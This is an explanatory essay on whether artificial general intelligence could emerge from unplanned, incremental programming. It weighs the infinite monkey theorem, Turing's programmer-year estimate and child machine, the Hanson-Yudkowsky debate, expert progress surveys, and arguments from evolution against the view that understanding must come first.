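# Could artificial general intelligence be reached by unplanned, incremental programming?

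## The claim, the monkey comparison and the reply

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do, including tasks its makers did not build it for. Narrow AI means a system for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, filtering spam or reading postcodes. Programmers have been writing narrow AI since the 1950s. People disagree about how anyone would get from there to AGI, and one proposed route needs no theory of intelligence. Programmers would go on writing software, keeping what works and adding to it. With enough years and enough people, this would produce a general intelligence that nobody designed as such and perhaps nobody can explain.

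Critics say that expecting unplanned, incremental programming to produce AGI is like expecting monkeys at typewriters to produce Shakespeare. Others reply that nobody has run the experiment, so the lack of AGI after decades of programming shows very little. People often make both remarks as jokes, but the two rest on different assumptions about chance, effort and evidence.

Definitions of AGI differ, which affects what would count as success. Kaj Sotala, in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, asks only for a mind that can learn and do roughly what humans can. He notes that a pocket calculator is already superhuman if speed of multiplication is the only measure, yet no manager would hire one and train it as an accountant. He prefers to rate a mind by the range of environments in which it can reach its goals, so a mind that excels in one environment and is useless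 in all others scores low. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea of a single scale. On that account, an excellent IQ test result does not justify assuming broad ability, and a silly mistake does not by itself rule out outstanding general intelligence. On either view, a programmer cannot assume that accumulating narrow successes amounts to progress towards AGI.

### Unplanned, incremental, random

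Work is incremental when it consists of many small steps, each adding to what already works. Work is unplanned, as meant here, when no design or theory of general intelligence guides it, even if each step is deliberate. A programmer working on a speech recogniser may know exactly what she is trying to fix, but her work is unplanned in relation to AGI because no one has a picture of the general intelligence that such fixes are supposed to add up to.

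A process can be unplanned without being random, and natural selection is the standard example. Mutations arise by chance, but organisms that cope better tend to leave more offspring, and the next mutations occur in those offspring. Thomas McCabe applied this to the mind in *Singularity Objections* (2008), a set of answers to sceptics that he posted to the SL4 mailing list. He wrote that nobody designed the human mind; it came out of genetic drift and selection. People might therefore not need to understand how a mind works to produce one, if they had enough computing power to simulate evolution. Processes like natural selection are called cumulative search because they keep each partial success and vary it, so later tries start from earlier gains.

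A process can also be both incremental and planned. McCabe mentions the Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate the whole human brain, and another team that had by then run one second's worth of a simulation as complex as half a mouse brain. Simulating half a mouse brain is a step towards simulating a larger brain, and the builders would have the brain itself as a design to follow, even if none of them could explain why it thinks.

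### The theorem

According to the infinite monkey theorem, a result in probability theory, a monkey that strikes typewriter keys at random forever will almost surely type any given text, including *Hamlet*. "Almost surely" here means with probability 1. If the monkey's output is divided into stretches as long as *Hamlet*, each stretch has the same tiny chance of being *Hamlet*, whatever came before it. The chance that every stretch so far has missed therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of stretches grows.

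This depends on three assumptions. Each keystroke must be independent of the ones before it. Each key must have a fixed, nonzero chance of being struck next. Either the time or the number of monkeys must be unlimited, since a million monkeys typing one stretch each have the same odds as one monkey typing a million stretches. The last assumption matters most, because for any number of monkeys and years possible in the physical universe, the chance of even one page of Shakespeare is practically nil.

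Nobody in the theorem reads the pages, either. A monkey that has typed the first act correctly is no more likely to get the second act right, and if it makes a mistake there, the first act is discarded too. This is blind search, which means trying candidates with no information about which are closer to the goal.

A computer program is also a string of characters, so the theorem covers programs as well as plays. If some program of finite length would amount to AGI, the monkeys will eventually type it, along with every faulty version of it. In this sense unplanned typing could produce AGI, but this is no help to anyone, because by the same reasoning the monkeys will also type a description of a cure for every curable disease and a correct forecast of next year's weather.

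The image of typing monkeys is older than computing. The French mathematician Émile Borel used it in 1913, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington in 1928, to describe physical events so unlikely that they will never happen. Eddington wrote that an army of monkeys would have a better chance of typing every book in the British Museum than the molecules of a gas would have of all returning to one half of their vessel. Cicero had made a similar point without monkeys, against the philosophers who held that the world arose from atoms colliding by chance. He argued that a great many letters thrown on the ground would not fall into a readable poem.

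In a popular story, the image has the opposite purpose. Thomas Huxley, Darwin's ally, uses the monkeys to argue that chance alone would eventually produce the diversity of life. The story is false, as the blogger hjalli notes in *breeding shakespeare not typing*. The argument would also have been odd for a Darwinian, since Darwin's theory depends on selection as well as chance.

### Three arguments that share an image

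When people bring the monkeys into a discussion of AI, they may be making any of three arguments.

The monkey comparison can suggest that effort will succeed eventually. According to the *Infinite-Monkey Theorem* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang that programmers have shared and added to since the 1970s, people cite the theorem "semi-seriously" to justify brute force, which means relying on computing power or labour instead of a clever method. The implication is that enough resources turn any technical challenge into a "one-banana problem", a job so easy that a trained monkey would do it for a single banana. An apparently older copy of the entry has the same remark about brute force and bananas, but not the later version's comment that the argument has had more respect since Linux vindicated the "bazaar" mode of development.

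The bazaar is Eric Raymond's name for the way volunteers built the Linux operating system. They released new versions early and often, anybody could send in a change, and a crowd of users found the faults. Raymond contrasted it with the cathedral, where a small group works in seclusion until the software is finished. (He also edited the Jargon File, so the remark about respect comes from an interested party.) Linux shows that a great many small contributions, from people who mostly never met, can add up to a system that no single person planned in detail. But the volunteers wanted it to behave like Unix, an operating system already two decades old, so they could compare their work with that. A few trusted maintainers also decided which changes went in. Linux is therefore good evidence that loosely organised programming can reach a known goal, but much weaker evidence that it can reach one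 nobody can yet specify.

According to an opposing argument, programming without a theory of intelligence is hopeless because it is only random typing. Taken literally, this is wrong. Programmers do not strike keys independently of one another, and they run what they have written and keep the parts that work. Even real monkeys don't meet the theorem's assumptions. In 2002, researchers from Plymouth put a computer in an enclosure with six crested macaques. According to the Jargon File entry, the animals hit the machine with a rock, urinated on it and typed the letter S a great deal. One of the researchers said the monkeys had noticed that pressing a key made something happen on the screen, and he saw a degree of intention in their typing.

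A more serious version of the randomness charge is that programmers may work purposefully on everything they can measure, such as speed, crashes and sales, and still have no idea which of their changes bring general intelligence nearer. If nobody can recognise partial progress towards AGI, they would be searching for it blindly. Whether anyone can depends on the nature of intelligence and on the available tests, which the theorem doesn't address.

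The remaining argument is that people have programmed computers for decades without producing AGI, so it is out of reach, or at least out of reach by these methods. The Jargon File has a comic version, in which some hackers maintain that the infinite monkey theorem must be false because Usenet, an early internet discussion network, would otherwise have reproduced all of great literature by now. The joke relies on an obviously bad inference, since the theorem concerns unlimited time and a few decades of Usenet posts have no bearing on it.

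Serious critics have made the same inference without the monkey comparison. In 2005 the inventor of the PalmPilot announced a new company to pursue human-level AI through neuroscience. Writing in *Skeptic* afterwards, the computer scientist Peter Kassan observed that experts had been promising such machines "soon" for decades and that they still looked far off. In *An AI skeptic writes*, the novelist Ken MacLeod (2008) published a comment from his friend George Berger, who had taught mathematical logic and followed AI since 1977. Berger called the field a "degenerating research program", the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's term for a line of research whose defenders keep patching their theory to absorb failures and no longer predict anything new. Peter Harrison's *Answering Singularity Criticisms* addresses a blunter complaint, that forecasters wrongly said human-level machines were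 close in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, and will be wrong this time too. Harrison answers that early computers looked as if they could match human reasoning because people had not yet appreciated how massively parallel the brain is. If he is right, the old forecasts failed for a reason that need not apply to later machines.

These critics have a stronger case than the Usenet joke because they count deliberate attempts at AI. But their argument also assumes that AGI does not yet exist, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, both well-known AI researchers, have argued that it does. A reader of the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of current AI, called them "miserably wrong" and said that nothing in generative AI is even remotely useful for reaching AGI. Much of this disagreement is about how to define AGI.

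Seventy years of failure count against AGI only to the extent that the people trying had a real chance of success. A critic who also claims that programmers type at random therefore weakens the argument from that record. Programmers typing at random would fail for longer than the age of the universe whether or not AGI was possible, so their failure so far would be almost no evidence about whether a better method could reach it.

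### The reply, and where it came from

The reply is that nobody has run the experiment, which would require a very large number of programmers to work on general intelligence for as long as it might take. Most of the world's programmers write software for banks, shops, phones and factories, so their work does not test the claim.

This reply answers the argument from the record, but not the other two. If a trial never took place, its failure cannot be evidence. But a critic who thinks that theory-free programming amounts to random typing will say that the trial would be a waste of time, and the reply gives no reason to think otherwise. Nor does it support an optimist who says that effort is bound to succeed, because a trial that never took place cannot be evidence of success either.

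Russell Maloney's short story "Inflexible Logic" contains a version of the reply, applied to actual chimpanzees. The Jargon File credits the story with bringing the theorem into programmers' talk. In the retelling by Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, the hero, Bainbridge, overhears a literary critic at a party say that six chimpanzees pounding typewriters for a million years would write all the books in the British Museum. Bainbridge learns that no one has ever tried it, so he buys six chimpanzees.

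The pieces of this exchange were circulating in AI discussions by early 2008. McCabe's message of 29 January includes the evolutionary argument that minds can arise without a designer. It also addresses the complaint that even simple AI, such as chess programs and self-driving cars, had been slow to improve. McCabe replied that most successful AI software isn't called AI, and that someone would have to survey the whole industry to know how far narrow AI had come. As far as he knew, nobody had. This is close to the claim that the experiment was never run, but he was saying that nobody had measured the progress, not that nobody had tried the experiment. The message doesn't include the monkey comparison. Parts of it match Sotala's text of October 2007 almost word for word, which suggests that such answers were already common among people who debated AI. Other messages in McCabe's series may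 have combined the monkey comparison with the reply, but the argument's first author is unknown.

Three positions come out of the exchange. The effort view is that enough programming work would reach AGI without a prior theory of intelligence. The understanding view is that AGI needs a theory or an insight that more programming will not supply. One commenter on Marcus's newsletter argued that a working AGI requires a design, and a design requires a completed theory. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* makes the related complaint that rival factions in AI have long shared the hope of building intelligence without understanding it. The untested view is that nobody has made the effort a fair trial would take, so past failure is weak evidence either way. A person can hold the untested view and still expect such a trial to fail.

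## The case that enough effort would succeed without a theory

### Turing's sixty programmers

Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, described the imitation game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In this game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected engineers to supply good enough hardware, so he thought the main problem would be programming, and he estimated how much of it would be needed.

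Turing began with estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which then ranged from ten billion to a million billion binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of the capacity. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than a billion binary digits, about 125 megabytes, to play the game well against a blind judge. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people working steadily at that pace for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

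The sum is easy to redo. A billion digits at a thousand a day is a million days of work. Sixty workers over fifty years supply 3,000 programmer-years, a programmer-year being one person programming for one year. That comes to 1,095,000 days if nobody ever takes a day off, which just covers it. With 250 working days a year the job takes 4,000 programmer-years, or eighty workers instead of sixty. The answer depends far more on the storage figure than on anybody's holidays:

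| Length of the program in binary digits | Days of work at 1,000 digits a day | Programmer-years of 250 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million (a practicable store in 1950) | 10 thousand | 40 |
| 1 billion (Turing's figure for the game) | 1 million | 4,000 |
| 10 billion (lowest estimate for the brain) | 10 million | 40,000 |
| 1 million billion (highest estimate for the brain) | 1 trillion | 4 billion |

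All of these figures cover the time it takes to type a program but leave out the time it takes to work out what to type, so they would be the same for a billion random digits. Turing concedes this in his remark about the wastepaper basket, since a programmer without a theory of intelligence would presumably throw away a lot of work.

Later writers have disagreed about whether Turing's estimate was realistic. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, thought that Turing had probably set the storage too low, but did not find the total number of working days far-fetched given modern programming tools. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018), in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, called 3,000 programmer-years tiny by the standards of many software systems. He estimated that people had put at least a million person-years into AI research since 1956, more than three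 hundred times Turing's figure, and were still not close.

Brooks's comparison is strong evidence against Turing's number but weaker evidence against the effort view, because the researchers he had in mind were split among dozens of subfields, each with its own problems, and were not all adding to one program. A defender can also say that the true number is larger, but if they raise it after every failure, nobody can test their claim.

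### The child machine

Turing wanted a quicker method than employing the sixty programmers, so he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and hoped that such a small mechanism would be easy to program. He assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Hall put this at some fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, or less than 1 per cent of the 3,000 years of work needed for the direct approach.

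On Turing's account, an experimenter can arrive at the right child machine without a theory. The experimenter builds one, tries to teach it, then builds another and sees whether it learns better or worse. Turing compared this process to evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because survival of the fittest is a slow way of measuring advantages, and because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will improve it. Tracing the cause requires understanding, but only of that one machine's faults.

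Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary programming, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Nobody would have designed the resulting adult machine in detail, which is close to what proponents of the effort view expect.

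Turing also argued that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child learning a poem this way would have to guess the text and be hit for every wrong guess. He therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give the machine orders in a symbolic language as well. He had built one simple child machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

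The monkeys have to type one exact text, whereas a teacher will accept any behaviour that is good enough. Turing thought there were probably a very large number of satisfactory solutions, and that trying candidates at random was therefore better than working through them in order. However, the chance of finding one at random depends on the proportion of candidates that are satisfactory, which can be tiny even when their number is very large. There are about 10 to the power of 300 million different programs a billion binary digits long. If only one in 10^100 of them amounted to a satisfactory mind, there would be more such minds than anyone could list, but a random search would almost certainly never find one.

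Hall also preferred the child machine because adults keep learning, forming concepts and drawing inferences. Anyone who programs an adult mind directly has to program those abilities anyway, and might as well write them first and let the machine learn the rest. He thought that AI researchers had spent the half-century since Turing trying to program the adult mind directly, and that by 2007 they were close to producing a mind with everything except the ability to learn and grow. He said the missing code might be short, but that writing it seemed to take more cleverness than anyone had shown so far.

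The child machine therefore leaves programmers with much less code to write, but that small piece of code is difficult. The effort view depends on programmers being able to write it by trial and error. If they can't, the plan needs an insight, and the number of programmers matters much less.

### Intelligence as a mass of details

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, doubts that any short program would be enough. He argued about this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI safety, on a blog in December 2008. In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson (2008) called it "pure fantasy" to think that human-level intelligence could be created just by feeding raw data into the right architecture. He used "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean its small modular ones. He expected a mind to need a great deal of good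 content as well as a good architecture, as cells, ecosystems and developed economies do.

Hanson sees "intelligence" as a name for being good at many mental tasks. He thinks people are good at many tasks because their brains hold many useful tools, and that a machine that did well across a similar range would probably need thousands of them. Software developers have been building up libraries of such tools for decades, and others can build on each improvement that a company sells. Hanson compares this with industry, which no blacksmith could have created in his workshop because it took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Nobody needed a theory of the whole before making any one of them.

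The effort view is strongest if a mind's tools are mostly independent, because thousands of programmers can then each work on a different one, and a failure in one place doesn't undo a success in another. Hanson therefore had some sympathy for Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. He thought academic researchers had little incentive to pursue content and wasted too much energy on architectures for systems that had too little of it.

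Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby wasn't an example of raw data going into the right architecture. Hanson agreed that a baby has both, but he thought that its genes also supply a lot of information about which patterns to expect and attend to, and that parents direct a child's attention and tell it lots of things. If he is right about genes, the child's brain, which Turing compared to a new notebook, already holds a good deal of information before any teaching begins.

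The way people reason offers some evidence for the many-tools picture. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Many fail when the rule concerns letters and numbers, yet solve a logically identical puzzle about something familiar. A commenter in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, a forum discussion, cited this as a sign that people lack a good general-purpose logic module. Another commenter accepted that adult brains contain many specialised modules, but held that these develop through a very general learning system. That would favour Turing, since a programmer might write the learning system and let the modules develop. The same commenter still agreed with Hanson that AI advances through many mostly independent improvements.

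The comparison with other apes can also support either side. Humans and chimpanzees diverged about five million years ago and have almost the same genes, but humans live all over the planet and chimpanzees are endangered. Hall concluded that humans had crossed some mental threshold, and that a general, unlimited ability to learn would explain it. Hanson thinks that human mental tools differ only modestly from those of other primates, but by enough to let people pass on innovations, and that the resulting culture accounts for the rest of the human advantage. If Hall is right, a programmer is looking for one special ability, but if Hanson is right, the programmer has to reproduce a large inheritance, much of which is outside any single brain.

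### Yudkowsky's objection and Hanson's answer

Yudkowsky thought much of this hope came from a wish to avoid the real problem. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* he listed popular plans for building AI without knowing how intelligence works, including running neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain, waiting for the internet to grow complex enough, loading a machine with common-sense facts, copying the brain part by part, and evolving an AI in simulation. He compared such plans to hitting the problem with a really big rock. An acquaintance of his insisted that AI would arrive as soon as somebody spent a quadrillion dollars on it, but couldn't explain how the spending would produce it.

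Yudkowsky granted that two of these plans, copying the brain and simulating evolution, would work given enough time and resources. He complained that people who don't know how intelligence works tend to conclude that it is impossible to know. He suggested that alchemists thought the Philosopher's Stone was merely very difficult to make, and memorised things they could do with acid because they lacked a knowledge of chemistry. Once scientists understood chemistry, the work became much easier.

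Hanson answered that insight is powerful but can be overrated. He argued that some systems are just a mass of details, and mastering them means mastering the details. He added that anyone counting on powerful future insights has to ask how often such insights come and how many AI would need, and he did not find the track record encouraging. In his own look at AI research, he had seen endless rearrangements of a few architectural ideas. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether a group of a given size could find them in a reasonable time.

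Both men were guessing how much of the AI problem, as Yudkowsky put it the next day, "compresses to large insights" and how much is unavoidable detail. Chemistry did compress, when a theory of atoms and molecules replaced the alchemists' recipes, but economics has not compressed an economy enough for a student to build one. These examples don't settle whether a mind is more like chemistry or more like an economy.

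Yudkowsky also gave a reason to distrust any estimate in programmer-years. He argued that ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do the work of a hundred researchers working for a hundred years, although both come to 10,000 researcher-years, because some results depend on earlier ones. More workers or more time also cannot make up for every lack of ability, since four chimpanzees do not add up to one human. Hall likewise argued that chimpanzees will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, no matter how long they work on it.

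One objection is that if some problems are forever beyond chimpanzees, AGI might be forever beyond programmers. Hall answered that science as a whole does not seem to have the limits of its members. A single researcher has a slow memory, grows set in his ways and dies. A community can try many different assumptions at once, and eventually someone's assumptions will fit the part of the world that the others could not understand. Hall could see no upper bound on what science might learn this way. This supports the effort view, since a large workforce would have an advantage that a few brilliant people lack. But the community in Hall's argument makes progress by changing its theories, so the argument is a better reason to expect AGI eventually than to expect it without a theory.

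### How far the tools had come

If intelligence consists of many tools, one can estimate how far each is from human level. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson began collecting such estimates in 2012, after a conference on the use of probability in AI. He asked people with about twenty years in a subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. He wanted them to judge the subfield as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. He guessed that his own part of AI had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance, without noticeable acceleration, and colleagues at the conference roughly agreed.

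He kept collecting answers until 2017. Melanie Mitchell said 5 per cent for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10 per cent for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie 20 per cent for natural language processing. Aaron Dollar said less than 1 per cent for robotic grasping, and Thore Husfeldt less than half of 1 per cent for explanations that humans can understand. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that meet a list of conditions, had passed human ability more than twenty years earlier. One would expect this spread if the tools were largely independent.

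Hanson concluded that at the current rate human-level AI was at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries. A subfield that covers 5 per cent of the distance in twenty years needs 400 years to cover all of it, and one that covers 10 per cent needs 200. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did the same calculation for each answer, and its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median of 372 years, counting from 2020. This assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If AGI requires every subfield to reach that level, the date depends on the slowest one, and Husfeldt's answer implies more than 4,000 years.

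In 2016 AI Impacts put a similar question to a larger group of machine learning researchers and got a very different result. The 107 answers it used implied a median of 36 years from 2020. Experience seems to explain part of the gap. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their subfield implied 24 years, and answers from the eight with at least twenty years implied 142. Two-thirds of all respondents said that progress was accelerating, so perhaps the less experienced researchers had seen only the faster period. AI Impacts also suggested that they may have thought their progress more significant than it was.

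Hanson's sample was small, about fifteen people he happened to meet at conferences and private events, and not all of them told him whether progress was speeding up. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, a table of the replies, records only nine answers on this: four for faster, two for slower and three for no change. The straight-line method has also done badly where its forecasts can now be checked. Cardie's 20 per cent would have put human-level language processing eighty years away, in the 2090s. Within about ten years of her answer, language models were writing fluent essays and computer programs that worked. One type of system improved at many language tasks at once, which fits poorly with the view that each tool needs its own long series of improvements.

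### The argument from evolution

The effort view has one success to point to, which is the evolution of the human mind. McCabe was not the first to appeal to it. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used the same idea in the 1970s, when he argued that the intelligence of animals should give engineers confidence, much as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more formal statement in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). It runs roughly as follows:

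1. Natural selection produced human-level intelligence, and did so by ordinary physical processes.
2. Natural selection has no foresight and worked without a theory of intelligence.
3. Engineers can also vary designs and keep the better ones, and they have foresight besides.
4. Engineers should therefore be able to produce human-level intelligence, and probably much faster.

The first two steps are hard to dispute for anyone who accepts that minds depend on brains and that brains evolved. They also refute the claim that a process without understanding could never produce a mind. Yudkowsky, who opposes building AI blindly, described the human brain as a haphazard thing that evolution built on top of a chimpanzee's. He added that if any smaller change to a chimpanzee had led to a technological civilisation, people would be having this discussion at that lower level of intelligence. So humans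 may be close to the least intelligent creatures that could raise the question, and engineers would not have to match an optimal design.

The argument first becomes doubtful at the third step. Engineers have foresight, but evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a planet full of animals living and dying at the same time. It is unclear whether engineers' advantages make up for that. The conclusion also doesn't show that effort would succeed without a theory, since engineers may use their foresight to work one out.

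### A success that observers were bound to see

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a subtler difficulty in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Only intelligent beings can consider how intelligence evolved, and they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere. This is a problem for people who treat its evolution on Earth as a sign that intelligence isn't very hard for evolution to produce.

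Suppose, for illustration, that the universe has 10^22 suitable planets, and that intelligence evolves on one in ten of them under one hypothesis and one in 10^18 under another. Observers would then evolve on 10^21 planets under the first hypothesis and on 10,000 under the second. Under either hypothesis, every observer would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet. If that observation is certain on both hypotheses, it gives no reason to prefer one of them. Evolution on Earth might have been a typical result of blind search, or it might have been one of 10,000 extremely rare successes.

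Whether that reasoning is right depends on how one should treat one's own existence as evidence, which is unsettled. Some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, which holds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. With the numbers above, the easy hypothesis has 10^17 times as many observers, so people following this rule should favour it overwhelmingly, and the selection effect does not weaken the case for it. Other philosophers reject the rule because it would also let people conclude, without observing the universe, that it must contain a great many observers. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that one can answer the objection wholly or only in part, depending on which such rules one accepts.

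Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits independently, supports the argument in a way that depends less on those rules. Crows and octopuses both solve problems and remember the results, yet the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system. Human observers would exist whether or not octopuses had become clever, so the selection effect does not guarantee clever octopuses. Their existence is therefore evidence that natural selection can get from a simple nervous system to flexible problem-solving without extraordinary luck.

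Convergence addresses the selection effect only for the steps between the common ancestor and clever animals. It cannot show that the earlier steps, including the origin of life and the first complex cells, were easy. Programmers can skip those if they start with a working computer, though anyone who wanted to simulate evolution from the beginning could not. Convergence also doesn't cover the later step from clever animal to language and science, which only one surviving lineage has taken. Every creature able to ask about that step belongs to that lineage, so the selection effect applies there in full. That step also matters most for AGI. A smaller worry is that Earth may be unusually favourable to intelligence, in which case crows and octopuses had the same luck as humans.

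### What evolution's method would cost

If intelligence is not a freak result of evolution, a programmer could try to produce it by copying evolution in a computer. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation this would take. She started with the amount that all the nervous systems on Earth perform in a second, which she also had to estimate, and added it up over the time since nervous systems first appeared. The figure usually quoted from her report is about 10^41 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), but *Moore's Law*, a page on a third-party wiki, gives 10^43.

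Even for the lower number, an exascale supercomputer, which performs 10^18 operations a second, would need about 3 million billion years. A million such machines would need about 3 billion years, most of the age of the Earth. The estimate covers only the nervous systems and leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world the animals lived in.

If intelligence rarely evolves, evolving an AI would take more computation. Yudkowsky allowed that it would work with enough computing power "even if you have to simulate a quintillion planets and not just one". At 10^41 operations per planet, that comes to 10^59 operations.

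A programmer could use far less computation than evolution did. Evolution selected animals for surviving and breeding, and most of the computation in the estimate went on creatures that were not becoming more intelligent. A programmer could select for intelligence directly, as Turing proposed, and think about which changes to try. Nobody knows how many of the estimate's forty-odd zeros this would remove. The *Moore's Law* page includes the objection that scientific research and natural selection among worms are such different ways of designing things that it makes no sense to estimate the computation needed for one from the other.

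People have tried artificial evolution on a small scale, with modest results. Brooks took part in the Artificial Life movement, whose members have studied evolutionary processes in computers since the 1980s. He reported in 2018 that despite early promise they still had no general simulation that kept evolving better systems, and had not worked out how to evolve even the rudimentary components of a complete general intelligence, even for very simple creatures. However, they had far fewer than 10^41 operations available, so they would probably have failed even if the method is sound.

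Hall suspected that more than computing power was missing. Any search that builds on its own results faces more possible next steps as the structure gets more complicated. By that logic, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall inferred that it has some way of keeping the search manageable. He pointed to the way genes represent an animal, which lets small genetic changes make many interesting differences to the body. Genetic programming, in which a computer breeds programs by mutating and recombining them, had reached a limit on complexity that evolution somehow avoided. If Hall is right, programmers who copy only mutation and selection leave out part of the method, and they may have to understand that part before they can add it.

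### Engineers don't work like evolution

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he thinks AGI is unlikely to be developed the way evolution produced the brain. Machine learning and evolution both involve two layers. When programmers train a system to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm repeatedly adjusts an inner one until the inner one plays well. Natural selection likewise adjusted the algorithm that the brain runs. Some people expect AGI to come about in the same way, with an automated search doing the real design work and producing a finished general intelligence whose workings baffle the people who ran the search.

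He prefers to compare the human genome with a program's code. A person's learning over a lifetime then corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking to what the trained system does. The engineers who write the code take the place of evolution. Turing's proposal fits this comparison rather well, since people would write a fairly small program and a long education would supply the rest.

Byrnes appeals to the history of engineering. People who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied how animals fly, worked out some aerodynamics, used whatever tools they had and tested one attempt after another. They did not breed generations of simulated animals and reward the best fliers. Moravec's comparison with flight still holds, since birds did show that flight was possible, but they did not supply the method. Learning algorithms have a similar history. People invented, programmed and understood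 all the well-known ones. They even wrote the whole learning algorithm for AlphaStar, a complicated system for playing the video game StarCraft, except perhaps for the values of some adjustable settings.

His explanation for the pattern is that automated search works best for algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, because it has to recognise trucks in all their shapes and colours, and a computer can run it thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, works by a few general principles that people can write down, and a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. A search that had to try millions of candidate learning algorithms would be impractically slow.

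Byrnes conceded that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, could be called a learning algorithm that an automated search discovered, because it learns things in its earlier layers and applies them in its later ones. He doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI by itself. That doubt is now the weakest part of his argument, because later language models can do much more with new material in a prompt.

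The engineers Byrnes describes don't wait for a finished theory of intelligence. They use trial and error and whatever they can learn about brains and algorithms, and someone who thinks enough effort would succeed without a theory could accept most of that. But these engineers understand the learning algorithm they end up with. If Byrnes is right, evolution shows that such an algorithm can exist, since human brains run one, but the time evolution took is no guide to how long programmers without that understanding would take to write it.

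## The case that understanding must come first

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that a few people expected to reach human-level intelligence by writing large numbers of programs of the kind programmers were already writing and assembling vast collections of facts. He reported, without survey figures, that most AI researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would succeed.

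McCarthy thought that programs could do only what their designers understood well enough to program. If people still beat computers at a task, or a computer needed an enormous amount of calculation to match them, he took this as proof that the designers did not understand the mechanisms the task requires. He believed that the computers of the late 1970s were already fast enough for intelligence "if only we knew how to program them".

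One of McCarthy's examples was the board game Go, which computers played very badly in 2007. He suspected that good players divide the board into smaller positions, analyse each one and work out how they interact, and that programmers had not captured this. Nine years later DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the best players in the world. Its engineers had trained neural networks on a very large number of games and combined them with a search through possible moves. They had not written down a theory of how people divide the board. McCarthy could have answered that AlphaGo needed a huge amount of computation, so by his standard the understanding was still missing. But the effort view only requires that the program win, which AlphaGo did without that understanding.

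McCarthy's remark about fundamental ideas also supports the understanding view less than it seems to. AlphaGo's engineers relied on new ideas about how to train networks, which are not a theory of intelligence. Someone can agree with the majority he described that AI needed new ideas and still think that trial and error will produce them. Defenders of the understanding view need to explain why programmers without a theory would fail to reach general intelligence however long they worked, and they have offered several reasons.

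### The monkey in the tree

The first-step fallacy is the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress towards AI. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, defined it this way. Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree "was making progress towards landing on the moon". Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) collects examples of the fallacy. People hailed the success of the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called its Watson system a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3 won praise as a step toward general intelligence.

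This monkey resembles a programmer much more than the ones at typewriters do, because it climbs on purpose, can tell when it is higher than before, and keeps the height it has gained. If it climbs a metre every second, it reaches the top of the tree in half a minute, but a straight-line forecast would have it reach the moon, about 384 million metres away, in twelve years. Nothing in the first twenty seconds would have shown the monkey that this forecast was wrong, because it was gaining height and reaching the moon does require height.

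Hanson's survey of AI experts is open to the same objection. An expert's estimate that a subfield has come 10 per cent of the way to human level is useful for a forecast only if the subfield's methods can also cover the other 90 per cent. Hanson used the answers to argue that AGI was far away. On the Dreyfus brothers' view, even that conclusion was too optimistic, because the experts may have been measuring progress made with methods that cannot reach human level.

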